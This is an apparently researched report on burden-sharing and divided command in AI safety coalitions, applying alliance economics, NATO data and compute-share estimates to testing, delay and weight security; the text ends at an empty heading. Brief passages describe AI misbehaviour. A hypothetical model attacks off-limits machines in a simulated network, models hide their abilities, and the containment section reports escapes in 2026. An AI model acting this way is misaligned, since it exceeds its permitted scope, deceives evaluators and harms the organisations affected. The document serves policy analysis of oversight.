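# Burden-sharing and divided command in multilateral AI safety coalitions

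## What members of a shared AI safety regime contribute and decide

A multilateral AI safety coalition is a group of states, companies or both that promise joint measures against the dangers of advanced AI. They may agree to test new models before release or to warn one another of accidents. Members contribute very unequally and rarely give one authority the final say over decisions. The effectiveness of the joint measures depends largely on how members divide the burdens and the decisions.

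Six governments and ten AI companies, including Canada, France, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" of November 2026, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies agreed to permit some independent testing, to give early warnings and to shut systems down when things go wrong. Libnanews's *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency announced the call without a timetable or a sanctions regime. Suppose that testers from two of the governments examine an unreleased model, and it attacks machines in a simulated network that its instructions had put off limits. The developer replies that the test was badly built. A second round would take six weeks, a team of specialists and a good deal of computing power, so the members would need to know who pays for it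 and who decides whether the model ships in the meantime.

*Burden-sharing* is how members divide the money, staff and access that a joint undertaking requires, and the advantages they give up for it. If the two governments pay the testers and the developer supplies the computing power, all three share the burden of the second round. Under *divided command*, a joint body can act only if two or more authorities agree, or if none of them refuses. Requiring both governments' testers to consent before the model ships would divide command over its release.

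A *public good* benefits all members whether or not they paid for it, and one member's use leaves no less for the others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate and disease eradication as examples in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, and ask how far the safety of advanced AI belongs with them. *Free-riding* means enjoying a public good while contributing less than one would if others did not provide it. A government free-rides if it closes its testing programme because a neighbour publishes its own test results anyway. Companies have a similar reason to contribute less, since each pays for its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

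Only some of what a coalition produces is a public good. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish public goods from club goods, which are not used up but which the owner can withhold from outsiders. A published test method helps everybody, but a confidential warning about a flaw in a model reaches only the governments on the distribution list. A coalition could therefore reserve such warnings for members that pay, though this would leave the others exposed.

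### What members contribute

Members can contribute money, expert staff, and access to models and computing centres. They can also disclose incidents and accept delays. Money is the easiest contribution to count, and governments have so far given little of it. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) expects rapid progress towards global rules only in a crisis, and cites the gap between public and private spending as one obstacle. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it founded its testing institute in 2023. Chatham House estimates that the major private laboratories spend more than that in a week. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026.

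A larger budget does not quickly produce more testers. Chatham House finds that regulators cannot hire enough technical staff to match the industry. Governments that have experts therefore lend them, which economists call a contribution in kind, meaning equipment, staff or services in place of cash. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

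Giving access costs little money but exposes the giver's secrets. Testers need the model before release, and a rule about training may require inspectors to enter the data centre where the model is trained. Developers are not always free to grant this access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and others not to share unreleased models with the British institute, and then withdrew the request. Chatham House judges that Beijing cannot accept outside access to training processes or to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

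Disclosing incidents carries a different risk, because a company that reports a failure informs its customers, its rivals and possibly its attackers. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* describes a proposal for a pilot programme by Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, who wants reports to include near misses, as they do in aviation. Governments may also lack incident reports to share. No federal law obliges American developers to report safety incidents to Washington, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents in September 2026, but it was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*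 (2026).

Delay is a contribution that budgets do not record. A developer that holds a model back for three months, or agrees not to train one above a certain size, gives up income, customers and part of its lead. A small part of this loss can be priced. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that a leading computing cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026. An owner that writes such a cluster off over four years loses about $120 million for each month it stands idle, and much less if the machines can do other work. The rest of the loss depends on what the model would have earned, when the developer would have finished it without the agreement, and whether a rival would have caught up, none of which anyone observes. The developer has the best information on all three, but it has a reason to estimate high if the coalition gives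 credit or compensation for waiting.

How much a company loses by delaying a release also depends on what its rivals do, whereas a contribution to a testing fund costs the same whoever else pays. A three-month delay mostly postpones income if every rival waits too, but if a competitor releases in the meantime, customers may leave and not come back. BetaKit lists Google and Meta among the companies that did not sign the Paris call, so a signatory that waits could lose customers to them.

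Most of this burden falls on the leaders, because a country or company without a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability reached so far) has no frontier release to postpone. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said in September 2026 that development needed to slow. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) describe the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were also planning very large share offerings, though OpenAI had postponed its own past the end of the year. Followers would bear some of the burden too, because a cap on the size of training runs could also block the joint frontier model that Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized economies to build.

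### What members decide

Someone has to decide which tests count, under what conditions, and what score is too dangerous before anyone can call the result in the Paris example a failure. Governments have started on the methods. A network of ten national and regional testing bodies completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The signatories in Paris also promised to work on a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format, as Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* reports. A common format makes two models comparable but doesn't settle how much risk is too much.

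Admitting inspectors is a separate decision, and more than one government may have a claim to it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that, by the paper's measure, American companies operate 48 percent of them. The host state can send inspectors into such a site, but the operator may also have to obey American law.

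Members must then judge whether one of them has complied. Chatham House finds that regulators mostly rely on what developers tell them or choose to show them. The accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not change that. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments, and Delo notes that it sets no reporting deadlines and does not require companies to notify a regulator. The same month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States and China did not join the call.

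The most serious decisions are whether to order a model stopped and whether to allow its release. If these decisions require everyone's consent, a deadlock over a release keeps the model off the market, while a deadlock over a stop leaves it running. In Paris, the developers committed to provide mechanisms for interrupting their models, which leaves them in control of those mechanisms unless a further rule gives another authority the right to order their use.

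A government that takes part in such a decision may be divided. Delo describes how China spreads oversight of AI over its cyberspace administration, its industry and science ministries, its planning commission and other agencies, with no central body for AI safety. China's consent could therefore require agreement from several of these agencies.

### Who holds the means

Developers need computing power, or compute, to train and run AI models, so it is what a coalition would most want to inspect. The common claim that the United States and China together hold about 90 percent of it comes from a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. In May 2025 the United States had 74.5 percent of the total performance of the AI clusters in Epoch AI's dataset, China had 14.1 percent and the European Union had 4.8 percent. The American and Chinese shares add up to 88.6 percent,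 close to the claimed 90.

The dataset behind the figure, which Pilz and colleagues (2025) present in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute. It includes less than 4 percent of the chips that Google designs for itself and almost none of those designed by Amazon, Microsoft or Meta. Epoch AI warns that any country's real share could easily differ by five percentage points or more, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. The page also counts machines by where they are located, but Abecassis and colleagues cite it for the stronger claim that the United States "controls" about three quarters of global capacity.

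A second figure of 90 percent describes who operates AI data centres. Three Oxford researchers, Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu, studied where specialised AI data centres are and who runs them; The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI development* summarises their work. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, a United Nations agency, they found that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. Because this is a share of data centres, it does not give either country's share of computing power.

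Newer estimates avoid the gaps in the cluster data by tracking chips directly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, of where AI chips have ended up since 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) sorts chips by owner.

| What the figure counts | United States | China | Together | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI clusters, by location, May 2025 | 74.5% | 14.1% | 88.6% | Epoch AI |
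| AI compute by final destination, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 82% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | over 75% | Epoch AI |
| Data centres that others use for AI work, by operator | not given | not given | over 90% | ITU |

"About four fifths" is therefore a safer statement than "about 90 percent" for where the chips are. The ownership figure for China excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that these make up roughly a third of the country's total, and including them would raise the Chinese share to between 7 and 8 percent. In every estimate that separates the two countries, the American share is at least five times the Chinese share. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, several times what all Chinese companies own together.

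Frontier model developers are even more concentrated. Using Epoch AI's database of notable models, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. National totals are only a rough guide, because much of the world's AI compute does not go to the leading frontier developers, according to Epoch AI. An agreement that limits frontier training would directly bind a handful of companies, most of them American.

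Public testing capacity is distributed differently. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers one, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Delo. Yet the main American testing agency has a budget of $15 million a year, while the British institute has nearly $90 million. In the Paris example, the government best equipped to judge the failed model might therefore have almost no domestic models at stake, while an American company would have to wait. These budgets exclude the companies, which hold much of the testing skill. In China, Delo reports, many of the strongest experts work at private institutes with no power to demand access to a model.

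### Where the evidence comes from

Little research directly tests how unequal payment or divided command affects an AI coalition. The coalitions are young. The network of testing institutes dates from 2024, and the Paris call is newer. Blomquist and colleagues offer a research agenda. Chatham House forecasts that serious cooperation won't happen until there is a crisis, but this is a political judgement that nobody has yet been able to check.

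Three older bodies of work have to substitute for direct evidence on AI safety coalitions. The economics of alliances covers who pays for a common defence and why. Studies of international regimes, such as agreements on pollution or arms, cover who joins, who complies and what persuades the reluctant. The record of military and scientific coalitions shows what happens when several governments direct one force or finance one laboratory. None of these fits AI exactly. Defence spending appears in yearly budgets, whereas the heaviest burden in AI may be a delay that nobody has priced. Private companies also own most of the models that an AI coalition would want to stop, whereas governments command their own soldiers.

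## Why the largest member tends to pay most

In 1964 the United States spent 9 percent of its national product on defence, while Belgium, much nearer to the Soviet army, spent 3.7 percent. Some observers blamed gaps like this on a lack of responsibility among the smaller members of NATO, the Western military alliance. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explained them by self-interest on all sides. If every country, large or small, did what suited it best, the largest would still pay more than its share.

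A government buys defence until one more unit costs as much as it is worth to that government. Forces that deter an attack on the whole alliance protect every member, so each government benefits from its allies' spending for free, and the more they spend, the less another unit is worth to it. Each government also ignores the benefit its own spending brings to the others, so every member buys less than would be best for the group. The member that values defence most stops buying last, and by then the others may already have all the defence they would pay for.

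In this theory, a "larger" member is one that values the shared good more in absolute terms. Richer countries usually value it more, but a poorer country that feels threatened can count as larger than a rich one that feels safe.

### Three states and one shared good

Suppose three states can each pay for safety tests whose results everyone can read. A state's payoff is v ln(G) − g, where v is how much it values the tests, G is the total that all three provide and g is its own spending. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each added unit worth less than the one before. One more unit is worth v/G to a state and costs it 1, so the state wants to add units only while G is below its v. Let v be 6 for the first state, 3 for the second and 1 for the third. If each were the only state paying, they would buy 6, 3 and 1 units respectively.

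If they kept this up as a group, they would have 10 units. At that level another unit is worth only 0.6 to the first state, so it saves money by cutting back until the total is 6. With 6 units, another is worth 0.5 to the second state and about 0.17 to the third, so they cut back too, and the first state fills the gap. Eventually the first state provides all 6 units and the others provide none.

At the efficient total, the three states' combined value for one more unit equals its cost. That combined value is (6 + 3 + 1)/G, which equals the unit cost of 1 when G is 10. The group therefore falls four units short, and the first state bears the whole cost of a good from which it gets 60 percent of the benefit. Its payoff after paying is about 4.8, while the second state, which values the tests half as much, gets about 5.4.

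The missing four units would be worth 3.1 to the first state, 1.5 to the second and 0.5 to the third. Together, these gains exceed the units' cost of 4, but no state gains enough to buy all four alone. If the three states split the cost in the ratio 60 to 30 to 10, each pays less than it gains.

| State | Value (v) | Spends on its own | Spends in the group | Spends if all share the last four units |
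|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 6 | 10 |

Even then, the first state pays 84 percent of the total cost. Dividing the cost of all 10 units in the same ratio would look fairer, but the second state would pay 3 for an improvement worth about 1.5 to it, so it would be better off refusing. A deal that every member accepts can therefore remove the shortfall and still leave the largest member paying a disproportionate share.

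The zeros in the example are extreme because the example leaves out income effects. A state that gets tests free has money left over, and it would normally spend some of that on more tests. Olson and Zeckhauser show that the burden stays lopsided even with income effects included. They imagine two countries with the same tastes and income per head, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, where Big Atlantis has twice the population. If Big Atlantis spends exactly twice as much as Little Atlantis, another unit of the shared good is still worth twice as much to Big Atlantis and costs both countries the same. They cannot both be content with that split, so either Big Atlantis will spend more or Little Atlantis will spend less.

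Extreme danger is an exception, because a country at war may put everything it gains from its allies into more defence. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American forces grew. Chatham House forecasts that governments will cooperate seriously on AI only in a crisis. If it is right, they would be cooperating in the conditions where, according to the theory, free-riding is lowest.

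The largest member also has trouble negotiating a smaller share of the burden. If it threatens to stop contributing, it puts at risk a shared good that it values more than any other member does. It also has less to gain from holding out than a small ally does, because the small ally's contribution is small and its own is large.

### The evidence from 1966

Olson and Zeckhauser ranked 14 NATO members by national product and by the percentage of it that they spent on defence in 1964. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.49, a value that chance would produce less than one time in twenty. For 1960 it was 0.635. Among 97 United Nations members in 1961, the larger economies also came closer to paying their assigned quotas in full, with a correlation of 0.40. For foreign aid, the correlation was strong in 1960 but too weak to be sure of in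 1962.

A better test came from NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots, for which the allies had negotiated fixed percentages. When a member pays an agreed percentage of each additional unit, the model no longer predicts that the largest will pay disproportionately. Allies with larger national incomes tended to spend a smaller share of their income on these facilities (the correlation was −0.54). The United States had 63 percent of the allies' combined income in 1960 and paid 37 percent of the cost. The countries and period were roughly the same as in the main test, but the payment rule was different and the pattern reversed. The rule may not fully explain the reversal, though, because the facilities stood in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries.

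NATO still has common funds of this kind. They came to about €4.6 billion in 2025, and a formula based on national income sets the American share at roughly 14.9 percent, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026). These contributions are a tiny part of what the allies spend on defence.

### When members also pay for themselves

Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 allies and the second-highest defence burden, 7.7 percent. It was fighting to keep Angola, a war that did little for Belgium or Canada. Without Portugal, the 1964 correlation between economic size and defence burden rises from 0.49 to about 0.73.

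In joint-product theory, which builds on cases like this, a single payment can buy both a shared benefit and a private one. *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler, 1993) surveys how the idea developed alongside the original model. Nuclear missiles that deter an attack on any ally are close to a pure public good for the alliance, whereas air defences around a city mainly protect that city. Even a small country that wants such air defences has to pay for them.

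In the three-state example, suppose the second state's spending also trains experts that only it can employ, which adds ln(1 + g) to its payoff. It now provides one unit of tests and the first state provides five. The total stays at 6 because the first state cuts its spending by the amount the second state spends. If the first state also gained something private from its own spending, the total would rise. Olson and Zeckhauser noted this possibility and drew the odd conclusion that an alliance whose members distrust each other may have larger forces, though it would coordinate them less well.

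Sandler and Forbes (1980) thought that private benefits had become more important after 1967, when NATO moved from relying on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation to flexible response, a strategy that gave more weight to conventional forces. Murdoch and Sandler (1984) also questioned how far NATO's defence was a pure public good. Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-Riding in Alliances*, report that Sandler and Forbes found that the correlation between national product and defence burden fell from 0.319 in 1960 to 0.099 in 1975, losing statistical significance after 1967. The decline fits the theory, but the figures depend heavily on the data used, since Olson and Zeckhauser had found a correlation twice as high for 1960 with other data.

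A regression by Oneal and Diehl (1994), covering 1950 to 1986, also found that the effect of a country's size on its defence burden fell, from an estimated 0.21 before 1968 to 0.05 afterwards, though it remained statistically significant.

Plümper and Neumayer doubt that the type of weapon explains much. If the United States could protect itself better against attack, it would run less risk in defending Denmark, so its "private" defences might make the alliance's shared promise more believable. They also object to every test that compares levels of spending, because the United States would have spent a larger share of its income than Denmark even if NATO had never existed. It had troops in some 150 countries and most of the world's aircraft carriers.

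They therefore looked at growth in spending among 12 of America's allies from 1956 to 1988. For each ally, they estimated how strongly its spending responded to American increases, and to Soviet increases in years when those were larger. They added the two responses and called any sum below 1 free-riding. Every ally except Portugal had a sum below 1, although West Germany's result changed with the model specification. The degree of free-riding was almost unrelated to the size of an ally's economy, with a correlation of 0.10. Britain, the largest spender of the 12, had the lowest sum.

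Geography explained free-riding better than economic size did. With Portugal excluded as an outlier, allies free-rode less if they bordered the Soviet bloc or lay just across the water from it. This weakens the claim that small economies free-ride most. It does less to weaken the claim that a country pays according to how much it values the good, since countries near the Soviet bloc had more to fear. Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge that their method does not count an ally as a free rider if its spending starts very low but grows as fast as that of the United States.

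*The likelihood of local allies free-riding* (Elias 2017) examines 144 American requests to local allies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. The allies were likely to free-ride 45 percent of the time, and their choice depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefit. This suggests that an AI coalition would find it easier to finance confidential warnings, which it can withhold from members that don't contribute, than published test methods.

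Lanoszka argues in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that Cold War governments did not free-ride as a first resort. He traces Europe's apparent underpayment to a bargain in which the allies agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. If he is right, forgoing those weapons was a contribution that defence budgets did not record.

### What NATO's targets measure

The United States still accounts for a larger share of allied defence spending than of allied output, but the gap is smaller than in the 1960s. In 1964 it accounted for 60 percent of the 14 allies' combined output and 71 percent of their defence spending. In 2025 it accounted for 52 percent of the allies' GDP and 60 percent of their defence spending, according to Airforce Technology's *Nato allies increase defence spending by 20% for 2025* (2026). NATO estimates the American share of spending at about 57 percent for 2026, according to Donmez's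 *NATO defense spending projected to top $1.8T in 2026* (2026).

Individual countries fit the theory less neatly. The 2026 estimates in Reuters' *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (2026) put defense spending at 3.17 percent of GDP in the United States, 2.69 in Germany, 2.56 in Britain, 2.22 in France and 2.1 in Italy. These are NATO's five largest economies, and among them the larger economies spend a larger share of GDP. But Lithuania, with a tiny economy, spends 5.33 percent, and Estonia, Latvia and Poland all spend more than 4.6 percent. All four border Russia, so they have reason both to value deterrence highly and to want forces that defend their own soil. Both versions of the theory can explain that, so these figures are a poor way to choose between them.

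At The Hague in June 2025, the allies raised their target, promising to spend 5 percent of GDP by 2035. NATO (2026) divides this into at least 3.5 percent for core defence and up to 1.5 percent for related purposes such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) projects that five allies will reach the 3.5 percent figure this year and 17 will reach the 1.5 percent figure. Spain obtained an exemption that lets it limit its spending to 2.1 percent, according to *Nato confirms that Spain reached 2% of GDP defence spending in 2025* (Hernández, 2026).

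Spain says it can supply the military capabilities NATO asks of it by spending 2.1 percent of GDP. A target set as a share of GDP cannot settle whether that is true, because it measures spending rather than the capabilities produced. Spain devoted 44.2 percent of its defence spending to capabilities in 2025, the fifth-highest proportion in the alliance and more than double the agreed minimum of 20 percent, according to ABC Color's *España y resto de países de la OTAN alcanzaron el 2 %* (2026). That is nearly 0.9 percent of its GDP, about what a country would spend on capabilities if it met the 3.5 percent target and gave them a quarter of the money. But equipment also needs crews, fuel and training, and a smaller total budget leaves less money for these.

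The totals also depend on what counts as defence spending. NATO includes the pensions of retired soldiers but excludes weapons that a member gives directly to a partner country outside the alliance. An ally that sent its tanks to such a partner could contribute more to the common defence than one with a large pension bill, yet appear to spend less. *An expanded investigation of alliance security free riding* measures burden-sharing more broadly by adding peacekeeping, development aid and global health spending to the military figures.

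Early figures can mislead too. In March 2026, every ally with armed forces appeared to have met the old 2 percent target in 2025. By July, NATO had replaced planned spending with official data on actual spending, and Albania, Slovenia and the Czech Republic had fallen short, as ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026) explains.

It is harder to judge whether targets make governments pay. Olson and Zeckhauser expected appeals to fairness to fail, because countries that contributed little were serving their national interest. NATO set its 2 percent target in 2014. According to CSIS, spending by the European allies and Canada then grew by 33 percent in real terms over eight years, or under 4 percent a year. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it grew by 54 percent in three years, or around 15 percent a year. The target stayed the same for most of that time, so the Russian threat probably raised spending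 more than the target did. However, American pressure also grew over the same period, and the spending figures cannot separate its effect from that of the threat.

### Who pays for testing AI

The model applies most directly to research and test methods that governments publish, since a second method adds to the first if it covers something new. It does not apply where contributions do not add up in this way, such as when one careless member can undo the precautions of the rest.

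Britain outspends the United States in the latest budgets cited by Delo, although NATO's 2026 figures imply that the American economy is seven to eight times as large as the British one. If the size of the economy decided who paid, the United States would lead by a wide margin. It would also lead if the presence of AI developers decided it.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated defence spending, 2026 | $1,030 billion | $110 billion |
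| Defence spending as a share of GDP, 2026 | 3.17% | 2.56% |
| Notable AI models developed in 2025 | 59 | 1 |
| Annual budget of the main AI testing body | $15 million | nearly $90 million |

Relative to GDP, Britain spends about 45 times as much on testing as the United States. The American agency would need close to $700 million a year to match it. China has no central body for AI safety, so it has no comparable figure. Two budgets are too few to establish a correlation, but they show that neither the size of a country's economy nor the number of models it produces determines what its government spends on testing.

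Political choice is a better explanation of who pays. Britain chose to fund a large institute although it had few leading developers of its own, while the United States has relied more on voluntary promises by its companies.

Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for this by letting attitudes and ideology affect how much a country values the shared good. Britain could be the "first state" in the example, with a high v, and America could be cutting back because Britain already pays. But if the budget is the only evidence of how much a government cares, the model will fit any budget. Testing it would require a separate measure of concern, or a record of whether the American budget fell when the British one rose.

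Public AI testing costs so little that political choices can strongly affect who pays most. Britain's defence budget is over 1,200 times that of its testing institute, which takes about 0.002 percent of GDP. Few medium-sized economies could match American military spending, but many could afford the best public testing laboratory in the world. They would also gain private benefits, including their own experts and perhaps more say over which tests become standard. Olson and Zeckhauser noticed a similar incentive in NATO's shared facilities, where a small country could gain prestige for little money by paying a larger percentage of the cost.

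### When companies pay by holding back

A defender of the American record could object that testing budgets leave out the country's main contribution, because American companies would bear most of the loss if a coalition asked for delays. Leaving one leading computing cluster fully idle for a month would cost about $120 million, more than the combined yearly budgets of the British and American testing bodies. In Lanoszka's account, Europe's decision to do without nuclear weapons is a precedent for contributing by giving something up.

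The objection is right that a low public budget does not prove that a country contributes little. But the objection helps the American case only where companies hold back and would not have done so anyway. A developer that delays a model because it is unreliable is mostly protecting its own product.

Another difficulty for the theory is that Olson and Zeckhauser assumed costs do not rise systematically with the value a country places on the shared good. They may well rise this way for restraint in AI, because the country with the most to protect from a dangerous model may also have the largest lead to lose. Suppose a unit of safety costs the first state in the example 3 instead of 1. It would then want only 2 units. The second state would provide 3 and the others nothing, so the member with the highest stake would free-ride on a smaller member, and the group would have half as much safety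 as before.

The outcome could be even worse for restraint, because the second state may have no frontier model to hold back and so could not take the first state's place. The second state can take over testing, and a unit of testing costs the two governments roughly the same. American companies' losses from delay therefore do little to explain why the US government spends a sixth of what the British government does on its testers. Delay cannot replace that spending either, because a model kept off the market for three months is no better understood unless somebody has paid to examine it.

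## When the least careful member sets the level of safety

A thief who wants a secret AI model needs to steal only the worst-guarded copy. If three laboratories hold copies and one doubles its security budget, the other two copies are no safer. An additive model, in which one member's spending can replace another's, does not describe this case.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, studied two kinds of goods whose size is not the sum of everyone's contributions. A *weakest-link good* is only as large as the smallest contribution, as when each member looks after one link of a chain. A *best-shot good* is as large as the largest contribution, as when many people pursue one prize and a single success is enough for all of them. Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions tend to fall short of the ideal by less for weakest-link goods than for goods that add up, and by more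 for best-shot goods.

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why cooperate?* (2007), sorts global problems in much the same way, into single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts. His chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) gives examples of each. Developing the polio vaccines was a single best effort, because American researchers made them for Americans and the whole world could then use them. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because a disease that survives in one country can return to all the others. Cutting greenhouse gases is an aggregate effort, because cuts count equally wherever they are made.

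### Paying the third state to be careful

The three states in the earlier example value safety at 6, 3 and 1 and pay 1 for each unit they provide. A state's payoff is still v ln(G) − g, but G is now the smallest of the three contributions instead of their total. The third state wants only one unit, because any more would cost it more than it is worth. The other two have no reason to exceed one unit, since their extra effort would make nobody safer. Without payments, the common level therefore cannot exceed 1. It could be lower, because a state that expects the others to provide only half a unit will provide half a unit too.

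The efficient level is much higher. Raising the level of safety by one unit costs the three states 3 in total and is worth (6 + 3 + 1)/G to them combined. Cost and value are equal when each state provides 10/3 units, or about 3.33.

| State | Payoff at level 1 | Payoff at level 10/3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.00 | 3.89 | +4.89 |
| Second | −1.00 | 0.28 | +1.28 |
| Third | −1.00 | −2.13 | −1.13 |
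| Total | −3.00 | 2.04 | +5.04 |

Only the changes in payoff matter here, not whether a payoff is above or below zero. The third state loses about 1.13 by moving to the efficient level, so it will refuse without compensation. The first state gains 4.89 and could use some of that gain to give the third state 1.13 or slightly more. Economists call this a *side payment*, meaning money, access or another benefit given to a member in return for joining or complying. The second state also gains, but it has little reason to contribute because the first state would come out ahead even if it provided the whole side payment. The largest member again carries a disproportionate burden, this time because it compensates another member for taking precautions as well as taking its own.

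The payment has to depend on what the third state does. At the efficient level, another unit is worth only 0.3 to the third state and costs it 1, so if it already had the money, it would cut back to one unit and everyone's safety would fall. The second state slightly prefers a level of 3 to 10/3, so it would stop at 3 unless the deal also bound it or paid it a small amount (less than 0.02).

The first state could instead pay 70 percent of the cost of every unit the third state provides beyond its first. Each additional unit would then cost the third state only 0.3, so it would choose to provide 10/3 units on its own. This subsidy would cost the first state about 1.63, more than the smallest lump sum that would work, but the third state would have no incentive to reduce its provision afterwards. The first state would still have to check that the precautions it was subsidising existed.

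Smallpox was an easier problem. In Barrett's account, the last country to eliminate the disease had a strong reason to do so, because it could then stop vaccinating. Some poor countries lacked only the means to eliminate it. Eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, and foreign aid for the whole campaign was about $98 million. Even so, governments gave grudgingly and the campaign nearly failed. Barrett thinks this was mainly because they did not understand how much they stood to save. An AI coalition would find it harder to show its members such a return, since nobody can count the thefts and accidents that precautions have prevented.

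A government can order careless companies in its own country to do better. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that drug companies compete hard but rarely by cutting safety, because regulators reject untested drugs and injured patients can sue. No such authority stands above states, so they have to rely more on paying careless states to improve than companies under the same law rely on paying each other.

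### Why it matters how unequal the members are

In the example, the weakest-link good reaches at most 30 percent of its efficient level, compared with 60 percent for the additive good. This appears to reverse Hirshleifer's finding because the example gives the three states such different values. If each state valued safety at 10/3, their combined value would still be 10, but the result would change completely.

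| How contributions combine | Level reached with values of 6, 3 and 1 | Level reached with values of 10/3 each | Efficient level |
|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 6 | 3.33 | 10 |
| The smallest counts | at most 1 | at most 3.33 | 3.33 |
| The largest counts | 6 or 3 | 3.33 | 10 |

Inequality among members helps when their contributions add up, because one member cares enough to provide a large amount alone. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, so inequality hurts because the member that cares least contributes little. Equal members can reach the efficient level of such a good without paying each other. A coalition of a few similar countries may therefore protect its secrets fairly well without side payments, but may need them once it admits a member with much less at stake.

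The best-shot row has two possible outcomes for unequal states. If the second state has already provided 3 units, the first cannot top them up to 6. It would have to provide all 6 itself, for an improvement worth only about 4.2 to it, so it settles for the 3 already provided. This is one way a best-shot good can fall further short than an additive one.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory on people who chose one after another. As predicted, they free-rode least when the smallest contribution determined everyone's benefit and most when the largest did. However, players who choose in turn can see what others have already done, but governments can seldom see how well another country guards its computers. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, analysed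 weakest-link goods when members know only their own costs. They found several possible outcomes and showed that even the best was inefficient, although the members were alike at the outset.

### Which AI safety tasks fit which model

A published safety method is close to a best-shot good. If one laboratory publishes a reliable way to tell when a model is hiding its abilities, every other developer can use it, and a less reliable method for the same purpose adds almost nothing. Methods for different dangers still add up. For any single danger, though, a rich government may settle for a small country's adequate test and never develop a better one. A method also protects only the places that use it.

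Each government's research funding adds to the total. A million pounds from Canada pays for as many researchers as a million pounds from the United States, and each grant is still useful if another government gives less. The exception is a project with a high minimum cost, such as a large computing cluster, where half the money may buy nothing useful.

Protecting model weights is close to a weakest-link good. A stolen copy can do whatever the original can, so strong security at one site cannot make up for weak security at another. The fit is imperfect because thieves do not always find the easiest target, and losing an old or weak model is less dangerous. Barrett describes a similar problem in defending against biological attacks. No country can rely on all the others to prevent an attack, so each is likely to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for instance by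 storing vaccines. Governments that do not trust one another's data centres may likewise spend on defending their own networks against stolen models.

A state without frontier models has no dangerous training runs to mishandle, but it can still be the weak link in protecting weights. If a foreign developer runs its model in a data centre there, the security of that copy of the weights depends partly on local staff, police and courts. American companies operate nearly half of the foreign data centre projects that Richardson and colleagues reviewed, although many of these may never hold a frontier model. The state's own intelligence service might also steal weights, or its government might ignore criminals who do. A coalition that admitted only countries with leading developers would leave out some of the places where a theft could happen.

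Containment during tests means keeping a model inside its test environment. If a single escape could do worldwide damage, containment would be a weakest-link good, meaning that the least careful tester would set the level of safety for everybody. The known escapes of 2026 harmed particular organisations, so every laboratory that avoided one reduced the total harm, and to that extent safety depended on the laboratories' combined precautions. Containment comes closer to a weakest-link good as escaped models become able to do more damage.

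### One contractor and four developers

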